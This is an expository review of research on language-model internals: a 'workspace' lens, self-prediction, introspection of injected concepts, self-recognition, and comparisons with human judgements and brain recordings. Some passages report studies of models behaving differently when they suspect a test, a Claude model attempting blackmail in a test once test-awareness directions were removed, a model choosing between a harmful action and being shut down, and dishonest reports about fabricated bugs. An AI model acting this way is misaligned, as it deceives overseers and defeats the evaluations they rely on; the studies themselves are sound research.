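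Other results are less favourable. *J lens a failed replication on GPT 2* describes a test of whether the J-lens can read early layers that the logit lens can't. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and Anthropic's researchers say they don't know whether small models have a workspace, so a failure there doesn't contradict the results for Claude. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more serious criticism. According to AXRLab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he used Anthropic's own code to examine open models and found no clear division into early, workspace and output layers. If that holds up, workspace layers may be a feature of only some models.

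### Shared words and separate machinery

The J-lens can make a model's processing look more unified than it is, because it describes everything in tokens. A face, a faulty program and a protein would all appear as lists of words even if separate mechanisms had analysed them. The Spanish experiment shows that the same word can appear in several tasks but matter in only some of them. The swaps are much better evidence of shared mechanisms, but the test of flexible reuse applied different questions to the same country, month, animal or number. It didn't test whether a story and a program use the same mechanism.

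Other evidence suggests that models often store the same information in several forms. The workspace paper cites work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model can represent a person's name or traits in one format while the text is about that person, and in another after the text has changed subject. The model could use only the first format to answer explicit questions about that information. So a model may have information about Nadia that helps it predict the text but that it can't use to answer a question about her.

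The poor results for number words could also mean that the model does small sums with separate machinery outside the J-space. Or the model may represent numbers in a form that the lens captures badly. This is plausible because other models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, and a single direction for each number word might miss much of that structure.

The lens shows which concepts are active but not how they are linked, another limitation that matters especially for stories and programs. For a story in which the key is in the box and the coin is in the drawer, it might display "key", "coin", "box" and "drawer", and it would display the same four words if the objects swapped places. So the J-space could hold the contents of a story, and we still couldn't see where, or in what form, the model stores the links between them.

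To test whether stories and programs share a binding mechanism, researchers could give a model a story in which the key is in the box and the coin is in the drawer, then ask where the key is. They could also give it a program that assigns "red" to one variable and "blue" to a second, then ask for the second variable's value. Next, they could copy the activity that selects the second variable from the program into the story. If both use the same pointers, the model should answer "drawer", the location of the second object, even though the program never mentioned a drawer. If the model still answers "box", the copied activity had no effect on the answer, and if it answers "blue", the activity carried the value itself. Repeating the test with what two characters believe would show whether the same pointers also work for people.

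## Do models represent themselves, and why would they?

A model that tracks Nadia's beliefs and the location of her key may also need a self-model, which is a representation of its own states, dispositions or likely outputs. Ordinary training doesn't directly require one, but there are reasons to think it would be useful, and researchers have tested models for several kinds of self-knowledge.

### Why a predictor might model itself

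Suppose a model is recovering files from a user's laptop, and each command it writes becomes part of its later input. Copying the files first makes more sense if the model will later check the copies before repairing the disk. A model that represented its own tendency to skip checks could leave itself a reminder to do this one.

Nadia also reacts to what she expects the model to do. If she thinks it is careless, she may insist on approving every command, so the model has to represent her view of it to predict her reaction. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an online essay from 2026, gives a similar example from chess. A player leaves a piece undefended and her opponent misses it. She makes her next move quickly, because a long pause might make him suspect that he missed something. The essay argues that post-training pushes language models towards this kind of reasoning, because it rewards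 them for satisfying people who have expectations about them.

A model doesn't need a self-model to predict its own next token, because its predictions already match the probabilities from which that token is chosen. A self-model could help only when a good choice now depends on what the model will do later, or when someone asks the model about itself. Neither is common in pretraining, where other people have already written the text.

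The essay also makes the bolder claim that prediction can account for a model's actions and goals without any reward or utility function. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system holds it. If predicting "I will copy the files" leads the system to copy them, that belief is an action. A goal is an outcome that the system expects and that depends on its actions, such as the files being safe. The sun rising can't be a goal because it doesn't depend on what the system does. This definition excludes goals that an agent expects to miss, such as most people's hopes of an Olympic medal. The essay acknowledges this gap and suggests that a strong built-in bias towards a belief might fill it.

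The essay's main evidence is a set of tests by Google DeepMind, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that a scenario was artificial and sometimes behaved unethically anyway. It behaved unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or simulation than when it suspected a trap. According to the essay, the model was predicting what would fit the scenario. But a model with a stable goal of giving testers what they want would behave the same way. The tests are evidence that the model's guess about other people's expectations affects its behaviour, but they don't show that it has no goals beyond prediction.

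*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides causal evidence that a model's guess about whether it is being tested affects its behavior. In a blackmail test, the researchers removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. In most runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

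### Networks that learn to predict their own activity

A network can get better at predicting itself by becoming more predictable. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small classifiers to predict some of their own internal activity as well as the correct category. The loss was

L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) |â − a|²,

where L_c is the usual classification loss, a is the activity of n chosen units and â is the network's prediction of it. The constants w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. Both â and a depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the second term by improving the prediction or by making the activity easier to predict. A unit that always has the same value, for example, is trivial to predict.

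The networks classified handwritten digits, small colour photographs or film reviews. After removing the extra outputs, Premakumar and colleagues measured each network's complexity by the spread of the weights in its last layer and by the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters the network effectively uses. A narrow spread means that many weights are near zero, so the corresponding inputs have little effect on the output.

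Both measures fell for all three tasks, and the second generally fell further when self-prediction was weighted more heavily. Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, although it rose a little for film reviews. When self-prediction was weighted too heavily, the smallest digit networks failed to learn the digits properly.

Premakumar and colleagues suggest that self-modelling might also make agents easier for others to predict, and so better at cooperating, but they didn't test this. Their networks predicted their own activity only because the loss required it, so the results don't show that language models form self-models. In the digit and review networks, the output layer could also have done well by copying, because it received the same activity it had to predict. That is much easier than a model predicting whether it will skip a check twenty steps later.

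### Can a model predict what it would say?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has information about its own behaviour that another model can't learn from examples. They asked the model questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts it hadn't yet answered. If it would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

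They fine-tuned each model on facts about its own answers, then fine-tuned a different model on the same number of facts about the first. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. Likewise, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

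In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its answers had changed. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35% of the time and the old behaviour 22% of the time. If it had relied on a fixed list of memorised facts about itself, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

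Binder and colleagues suspect that the model computes internally what it would output and then uses the result to answer. If so, it doesn't need a stored description of itself, just as you don't need one to know what you would say if someone asked your name. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. A short internal calculation can produce "Fuji" but not a whole story. Predicting a long series of commands on Nadia's laptop would be more like predicting the story.

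Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model might predict itself well just because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. They therefore compared nearly identical models, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting weights.

Their method uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model's implicit preference is

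log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

the difference between the log probabilities it gives the two sentences. Its stated preference comes from asking which sentence is better and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. If a model has special access to its own knowledge, its stated preferences should match its own implicit preferences better than those of a near-twin.

The 21 open models tested, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, showed no such advantage. The models judged grammar well by both methods, but the correlation between stated and implicit preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. The results were similar when models chose the next word in a text, including nonsense texts with no right answer for all the models to agree on.

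The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Song and colleagues didn't fine-tune their models, and before fine-tuning, the models in the other study did little or no better than always guessing the most common answer. Language models therefore don't seem to have much of this ability by default, but can acquire some of it through training. The objection about similarity still applies to the trained models. If a model predicts its own behavior using the same processes that produce it, a very similar model could use the same method and do nearly as well, much as people can use their own reactions to predict a friend's. Whether the model's self-prediction counts as introspection depends on whether introspection has to be something only the model itself can do.

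### Noticing an injected concept

A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and ask the model what it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calculated a vector for a word such as "dust" in much the same way as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotions. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activity, added the vector, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

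He requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. The dependence also has to be internal, so a model that infers its state from its own earlier words doesn't qualify. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may say "I am thinking about love" just because "love" has become the likeliest word. Asking whether it detects anything is a better test, because the push doesn't directly make the model more likely to say "yes".

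With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing a thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. None of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The injection might have made the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, and claiming to detect a thought would have given it a way to do so. But when the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

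The model failed more often than it succeeded. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When it succeeded, it often described how the thought felt, but the experiment did not check those descriptions. When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injection.

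Models that had only been through pretraining were no more likely to report an injected concept when there was one than when there wasn't, so post-training seems to be important for reporting such states, though it may matter less for detecting them. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not researchers had injected a concept, but its intermediate layers showed signs of detection. Changing the prompt raised accuracy to as much as 84%. A model that answers "no" may still contain information about the injection.

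It is less clear what the models detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) separates noticing an injection from naming it and tests 500 concepts. Detection rates varied widely between concepts, and a linear model given only the concept vectors explained 44% of the variation. Lindsey found that strong random vectors, which don't stand for any concept, made Opus 4.1 report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and that the words it named followed no obvious pattern. The model might detect that its activity is unusual and then, in some cases, separately work out which concept was injected. That would still be self-knowledge, but less direct than reading one's own thoughts.

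In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put the word "bread" in the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model answered that it was an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector into the model's activity before that word, it answered that the word was intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer evidently depended on the model's earlier activity as well as the text.

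### How post-trained models recognise their own text

Models also respond differently to their own writing without being asked about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions, then read their own and one another's answers. The researchers measured the entropy of each next-token prediction, which is lower when the reader is more confident. All five models were more confident when reading their own answers than any other model's. This can't be explained by one model writing especially predictable text, because then all five would have been most confident when reading that model's answers.

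The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had only been pretrained, showed almost no difference between texts. Among post-trained models, the effect was essentially absent at 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

In OLMo-3 32B, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning on example replies, but only when the text was in the Assistant's turn. Training on preferred and rejected replies extended it to text elsewhere, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers strengthened it. This order doesn't fit neatly with the argument from self-prediction, because the effect began during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from fixed examples and never receives its own outputs as input. Self-recognition therefore doesn't require a feedback loop, though one may strengthen it.

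G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to surprise. If a model gave the latest token a probability p, its surprise is S = −log p. Suppose the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1. The surprise is then 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for "yes" and 2.30 nats for "no". If the model writes the text itself by sampling from these probabilities, its average surprise equals the entropy H of the prediction, about 0.33 nats. Its average surprise is usually higher on text by another writer.

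They then varied the latest token and measured the entropy H′ of the next prediction. The results roughly followed a straight line,

(H′ − H) / H ≈ α(S − H) / H + β.

The slope α was positive and similar in every setting, so a token that surprised the model more than expected made its next prediction less certain. This was true of the base model too. The constant β was close to zero for web text but strongly negative at the start of an Assistant reply, where the model became more confident even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

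This suggests a fairly modest form of self-recognition. A model's own text is unsurprising to it, so it can become more confident when reading it without representing that it was the author. Other results suggest that self-recognition involves more than this. When the researchers replaced only the Assistant's words with another model's, keeping the model and the chat format the same, the model represented surprise and entropy in nearly unrelated directions.

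Post-trained models also settle on a topic before they begin to write. When researchers asked the post-trained Llama 50 times to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it chose the same food much more often than the base model did. When they started its answer with "Haggis is", it was less confident in the text that followed than when the user had asked about haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern.

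The same model can sometimes report that researchers wrote the start of its answer. To find out how, G. and Lindsey changed what it could retrieve from the user's question. In one case, the model had freely chosen a food and correctly said that nobody had started its answer for it. When they replaced the stored activity at the question with activity from a question about haggis, the model wrongly said that somebody had. Similar replacements produced false reports for all eight topics they tried. The opposite change, making the stored question match an opening that researchers had written, greatly reduced correct reports for all five topics tested. Both changes worked even when made after the model had finished its answer.

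| Internal signal | Effect on confidence in the next token | Effect on the verdict about who started the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the latest token | Strong when researchers changed it | None |
| The model's representation of its own entropy | Almost none when researchers changed it | None |
| Activity stored at the user's question | Not tested by this edit | Strong when researchers changed it |

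Researchers could easily read the model's representation of its own uncertainty, but changing that representation barely affected how uncertain the model was. The representation of surprise did affect it. Neither representation contributed to the model's explicit verdict about its own text, so its automatic reaction to the text and its report about the text seem to use separate mechanisms.

G. and Lindsey interpret the activity at the question as the model's stored intention, but that activity must also contain the question. After the edit, an answer about pizza follows what looks like a question about haggis, which might make any reader suspect a mistake. The model could therefore be checking whether the answer fits the question rather than an earlier plan. Its ability to detect a planted opening before any edit is better evidence for an intention, because haggis is a good answer to a request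 for a food.

### How post-training changes the model's point of view

Post-training also changes what a model represents while it reads a user's words. In the workspace paper, researchers applied the J-lens to a post-trained Claude model and its base version as they read a message from a user who had taken too much Tylenol and was now free of pain. Before the message reached its request, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the post-trained model, and "pain", "now" and "feels" in the base model. When users mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" appeared more strongly in the post-trained model during the user's message, although both models later wrote sympathetic replies.

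One possible reason is that a post-trained model no longer has to predict what the user will write next, so it can use the user's text to prepare the Assistant's reaction. This is compatible with Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that Claude represents the Assistant's emotions in the same directions as anyone else's, because a model can use the same representations for every character and still use them most often for the Assistant.

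Some contents of the J-space resemble self-monitoring. The words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared there just before the post-trained model replied as another character, but not before it replied as Claude. In another test, the researchers asked the model to choose between two reasonable options, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, and started its reply with the option it normally rejects. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, yet 88% of the time the model still defended the option and its reply gave no sign of the conflict. When they started its reply with a factual error or someone else's implausible choice, it defended the statement only 3% of the time.

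The base model showed these signals weakly or not at all. The two models also differed when the researchers repeated the test of copying a sentence without thinking about a certain concept. Both nearly always failed, but "damn" appeared in the J-space in 82% of the post-trained model's trials and 30% of the base model's. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% and 17%, respectively. The researchers tentatively read this as a reaction to the failure, but the words could be a response to the instruction, since someone told not to think about a bridge can expect to fail. The experiment had too few successful trials to tell these explanations apart.

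### Is the self-model human-like or borrowed?

A model could learn from any novel to write "damn" after a failure. Since the J-lens shows only words, a signal of failure that wasn't at all like human annoyance might still appear as "damn". The model's descriptions of itself can also come from training rather than from examining anything inside itself. It may correctly describe itself as a transformer because developers trained it to. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the one when it adds was borrowed from people and wrong. People misreport their own mental processes too, so such mistakes don't by themselves make a self-model less human-like.

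*The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper, asked models which descriptions of their identity they preferred. According to *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, GPT-5.2 preferred to be described as a mechanical process or a tool, and strongly rejected descriptions that gave it values or personhood. Claude models preferred to be described as an agent with consistent intentions and patterns of behaviour, and earlier GPT models also preferred descriptions of themselves as more than a mechanism. The models were probably all trained on much of the same writing about people and AI, so post-training is a likely source of the difference. The essay suggests that developers may have trained GPT-5.2 to play down a rich self-model, but its preferences are equally consistent with having learned a different description of itself and having little self-model beyond it.

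The paper also tested whether these descriptions affect behaviour. A model with an assigned goal had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the description of its identity in the prompt altered its choices about as much as changing the goal did. A self-description can therefore influence what a model does even when it clearly comes from the prompt.

Llama and Qwen models each respond differently to their own writing than to other text. This is harder to explain as borrowing from general descriptions of people or AI, because a model couldn't learn from those descriptions which sentences it was likely to write. People also react differently to their own words than to other people's, so the content is similar. But there is no good evidence yet that the algorithm is similar, because nobody has shown that people do this by tracking how surprising each word is.

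Training a model to describe itself in terms learned from people can also make the description more accurate, because the model starts to behave more like it. In the workspace paper, researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained it to reply with reflections based on principles that Anthropic had written, but never trained it on how to finish the tasks. When they later tested it without interruptions, its average dishonesty score in reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal did not change the original model's score.

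## How closely do model representations match human brains and judgements?

Researchers can also start with data about people and test how well a model fits it. Some studies compare people's and models' judgements of which items are alike. Others use a model's activity to predict recordings of people's brain activity. Both methods mainly provide evidence about geometry, although moment-to-moment brain recordings can also provide some about the algorithm.

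### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. If the third object is a table, people might pair the tomato with the milk because both are food. If it is wine, they might pair the wine with the milk instead. The third object supplies the context, so people don't have to rate similarity on a scale that each might use differently.

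With enough of these judgements, researchers can fit a short list of dimensions and give every object a weight on each one. Here are some invented weights.

| | Food | Drink | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Milk | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

To get the similarity of two objects, you multiply their weights on each dimension and add up the results. This gives 1 for tomato and milk, 2 for tomato and wine, and 3.25 for milk and wine. The predicted chance that someone pairs the milk with the wine, and so leaves out the tomato, is

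exp(3.25) / [exp(3.25) + exp(2) + exp(1)] = 0.72.

The chance of leaving out the milk is 0.21, but would fall to 0.09 without the dimension for red. A system that ignores colour would therefore still agree with people about many objects and disagree mostly when colour matters.

People also disagree with each other, which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts this limit at about 67% for a large set of judgements about photographs, based on 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

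### Sixty-six dimensions

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now long out of date. They used about 4.7 million triplets that people had already judged, drawn from 1,854 objects. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini received photographs. They kept 66 dimensions for each model because an earlier study had found 66 for people, so the match is not itself evidence of similarity.

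| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the dimensions in predicting the same system's choices | 57% | 63% | 64% |
| Highest achievable accuracy | 65% | 74% | 67% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83% | 78% | 87% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human dimension | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

The first row shows how well 66 dimensions summarise each system, not how well the models predict people. Du and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's dimensions reached 87% of the highest achievable accuracy, but guessing would have reached 51%. The dimensions therefore achieved 74% of the possible improvement over guessing.

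The last row compares the models with people more directly. All three systems had dimensions for food, animals and technology. Only people had dimensions for particular colours, such as red and black, and for some shapes, such as tubular. The models made finer distinctions between kinds of object, with separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock.

GPT-3.5 may have lacked colours partly because the descriptions seldom mentioned them, but that can't explain the result for Gemini, which was given the photographs. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also found that representations derived from language models diverged from human judgements on visual dimensions. This fits the weaker match on sensory and motor features that Xu, Peng and their co-authors (2025) reported.

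A model's choices can be more human-like than its internal vectors. Qwen2-VL is an open model that accepts images. For 48 of the objects, the similarities implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, compared with 0.42 for the similarities between its internal vectors. Those vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, so later parts might have matched better. For the text model Llama 3.1, the two correlations were almost the same (0.51 and 0.49).

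Such a gap might arise because a model can work out which objects people would pair without storing them in that arrangement. If so, its apparent geometry might change with the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested this by estimating the structure of 30 concepts in more than one way, including from lists of their features and from triplets. The estimates agreed for people but not for the language models of the time.

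### Categories and typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal vectors of more than 40 language models with classic psychology data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The researchers grouped each model's vectors using k-means, which puts nearby points together, and measured how well the groups matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers.

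Models didn't need to be large to do this. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and much simpler word embeddings did about as well as recent language models. The broad categories, like the circle of months, therefore seem to follow from fairly simple patterns in how people use words.

The models did much worse at distinguishing typical members of a category from unusual ones. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "bird" was closer to the vector for "robin" than to the one for "penguin". In the models' input layers, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models trained to predict the next token. But Shah and colleagues warn that such results can depend on how researchers represent the category. The average of many birds' vectors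 might represent it better than the vector for the word "bird", which people also use in other ways.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a set of groups by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group),

where I(X; C) is the information that an item's group gives about which item it is, and β sets the weight of the second term. A lower score is better. If you sort eight animals into two groups of four, the first term is 1 bit. If every animal has its own group, it rises to 3 bits, but the distances are all zero.

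The models' groups scored better than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that people give up statistical efficiency to keep concepts rich and flexible. But the test favored the models' groups because it rewarded small distances within groups, which k-means is designed to produce. People didn't form their categories with that aim. The results on typicality are better evidence that models and people differ.

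### Predicting brain activity

To compare a model with a brain, researchers record people's brain activity while they read or listen, and give the model the same text. For each small region of the brain, they fit a regression

ŷ = w·h + b,

where h is the model's vector for a sentence and ŷ is the predicted brain response. They then test the regression on other sentences. The correlation between predicted and actual responses, often divided by the highest value that noise in the recordings allows, is called a brain score.

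AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tracked how this match changed during training. They tested models of eight sizes at 34 points over about 300 billion tokens of training and compared them with five sets of brain recordings. They focused on the language network, the brain system that responds more to sentences than to computer code.

The match grew mainly as the models acquired formal competence. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) defines this as knowledge of the rules and patterns of language, such as knowing that "the keys is here" is ungrammatical. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, for example to work out where someone left the keys. It relies on different mechanisms in the brain.

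The models' functional competence kept improving later in training, but AlKhamissi and colleagues found that it was less closely related to how well the models matched the brain's language network. Once the models became better than people at predicting text, further improvement in prediction was no longer associated with a closer match to brains or behaviour. We would expect this if the language network does little of the reasoning that the models were still learning. The findings don't rule out a growing match with other brain systems.

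*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found a similar pattern. Most people process language mainly in the left half of the brain. Between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training, a model began to predict activity in one half better than the other, and also began to write well-formed prose. Its scores on tests of mathematics, science and common sense didn't change in step with the asymmetry.

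Brain recordings with precise timing can also show whether brains and models process language in a similar order. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 language models with brain recordings of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers best matched later ones. This suggests a fairly loose similarity in algorithm. Any system has to identify a word before using it to interpret a sentence, so two systems could follow the same order while computing each stage differently.

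### What a high brain score can hide

Some features that predict brain activity have little to do with meaning. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi et al., 2024) re-examined recordings that an influential earlier study had used to compare brains with language models. Even untrained models had predicted these recordings surprisingly well. The paper found that, in recordings of people reading short passages, the untrained models predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and a sentence's position in its passage already predicted. Those two features, together with vectors for individual words, also accounted for most of the trained models' predictive performance.

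How researchers split the data can also inflate scores. Brain activity drifts slowly, so consecutive sentences tend to produce similar recordings whatever they mean. If researchers randomly assign sentences to fitting and testing, many test sentences will have been read just before or after one used for fitting. Feghhi and colleagues showed that a feature recording only this closeness in time could then outperform language models. Assigning each passage as a whole to either fitting or testing avoids the problem.

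Researchers can correct for simple features by measuring how much more variation a model explains when added to them. Suppose length and position explain 20% of the variation in a brain region's activity, and a language model alone explains 21%. If together they explain 23%, the model adds only 3 percentage points. Srikant and colleagues used sums of random token vectors as a similar check in their study of programs.

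A flexible regression can also hide differences in geometry. For example, a brain region might respond only to how concrete a sentence is, while a model carries that information in one direction out of 4,000. The regression can give that direction a large weight and ignore the rest, so the score could be nearly perfect even though the two systems arrange sentences very differently.

In Du and colleagues' study, how closely the models matched the brain depended on the method of comparison. They compared the models' dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs, using the dimensions from human judgements as the standard. When they compared patterns of similarity, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones and Gemini's about 85%. When they fitted a regression for each small region of the brain, GPT-3.5's reached 90% and Gemini's nearly matched the human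 ones. The match was strong in areas that respond especially to faces, bodies and scenes. But they had to use additional fitted models to estimate where each photograph fell on each dimension, and this may have contributed to the match.

*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case in which the models that best predicted neural activity did not match key properties of the circuit that produced it. *Back to the Feature* argues that a single score doesn't show which of a model's dimensions are responsible for the match, and proposes examining the dimensions separately.

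*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* still found correlations between models and brains after reducing the number of dimensions and when using other measures of similarity, so these problems may not explain the whole match. The correlations are weak evidence about how a model works, but they suggest that models and brains carry some of the same information about language.

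### Reading times and better predictors

Researchers can also compare models with people using reading times, which don't require a brain scanner. People tend to slow down at words they don't expect, so researchers check whether readers spend longer on words to which the model assigned a low probability.

Shah and colleagues point to studies in which larger language models predicted people's reading times no better than smaller ones, and in some experiments did worse. A likely reason is that large models have learned far more rare names and phrases than any reader. If a large model gives an obscure surname a probability of one half because it was trained on the person's biography, it will predict that people read the name quickly. A small model that gives the name a probability of 1/64 will predict the reading time more accurately, even though it is worse at predicting the text.

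Some researchers argue that larger models contain more human-like expectations in their earlier layers. Shah and colleagues note that surprise calculated from middle layers sometimes matches human behaviour or brain responses better than surprise from the last layer. Perhaps the model forms a rough expectation first, then refines it with knowledge that most readers lack.

This is plausible, but a large model also has more layers to choose from, and the best of 80 layers may match well partly by luck. Gröger and colleagues found the same problem when comparing networks. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer with one set of readers and texts and testing it on another. Even if the match holds up, it would show that a large model forms a human-like expectation in an earlier layer, while the text it writes still depends on a less human-like one.

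### Do brains share what networks share?

If networks and brains converge on the same representations, the features that different networks share should also be the ones they share with brains. Hosseini and others reported evidence for this in 2024. Language models predicted brain responses better for sentences that different models represented alike than for sentences they represented differently. The researchers found a similar effect for images and vision models.

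Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, found that vision networks with different architectures and training tasks shared a set of representational dimensions, and that these matched human brain activity better than dimensions found in only one network did. This is consistent with convergence, but we'd expect some of the effect even without convergence, because a dimension that appears in only one network may be an accident of its training that a brain would have no reason to share.

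*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) found that the images that different people's brains represented consistently were not generally the ones that different vision networks represented consistently. This was true even in the higher visual areas most involved in recognising objects. Noise in the brain scans could explain part of this mismatch, although consistency between people's brains was still well above chance.

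Both findings can be true, because networks and brains might share a few broad dimensions, such as whether something is alive, and still differ in which particular images they represent consistently. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems count against any strong claim that they all converge on one representation. An "Umwelt" is the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it, given its senses and needs.

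### How much of the match is inherited?

*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that people build models of the world by acting in it, and that their sentences reflect those models. A language model could learn part of them from the sentences, much as you can learn about a city you've never visited. The argument assumes that similar behaviour in similar environments implies similar internal models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition is a good reason to doubt that assumption, because the model gets the same answers as a schoolchild by different steps.

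*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that language models match brains only when they are trained on human language, so the architecture alone is unlikely to produce the match. But a network that has never learned English can't represent much about an English sentence, so we would expect this result whether models inherit the similarity from human text or arrive at it independently.

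Vision networks trained without text provide a better test. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained only on visual tasks agree with people about which images look alike, even though nobody trained them to imitate human perception. This is fairly good evidence that networks and people converge independently in how they judge visual similarity.

The match is weaker for meaning. Du and colleagues found that SimCLR, which learns from images without labels, acquired hardly any dimensions based on meaning. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices by a vision network and found that the network relied more on visual properties, whereas people relied more on meaning. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a vision network's match with people's choices depended much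 more on its training data and objective than on its size and architecture, which hardly affected it.

The human dimensions suggest why. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists all 66, including "circular or round", "valuable or precious" and "feminine (stereotypical)". A photograph of a ring shows that it is round, but not what it costs or whom people expect to wear it. A language model can learn all three from text, including the expectation about who wears it, which depends on human convention.

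However, SimCLR is much smaller than the language models, and a still photograph doesn't show what happens when someone uses an object. A larger network trained on video might learn that knives are dangerous without any text. Vision networks can also inherit similarities from people, because labels reflect the categories people use and even unlabelled photographs reflect what people thought worth photographing.

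Researchers could separate the explanations better by changing one source of human influence at a time.

| Comparison | Result expected from inheritance | Result expected from convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Matched networks trained on video, with and without text | Human-like dimensions appear only with text | They appear in both |
| Photographs chosen by people, and footage from cameras that nobody aims | The match with people is much weaker for the footage | The match is about the same |
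| Models trained on different languages, tested on triplets that their speakers judge differently | Each model agrees with speakers of its own language | The models agree with each other |
| Networks without text, compared with human and monkey brains | Dimensions learned only from text match human brains but not monkey brains | Dimensions learned without text match both |

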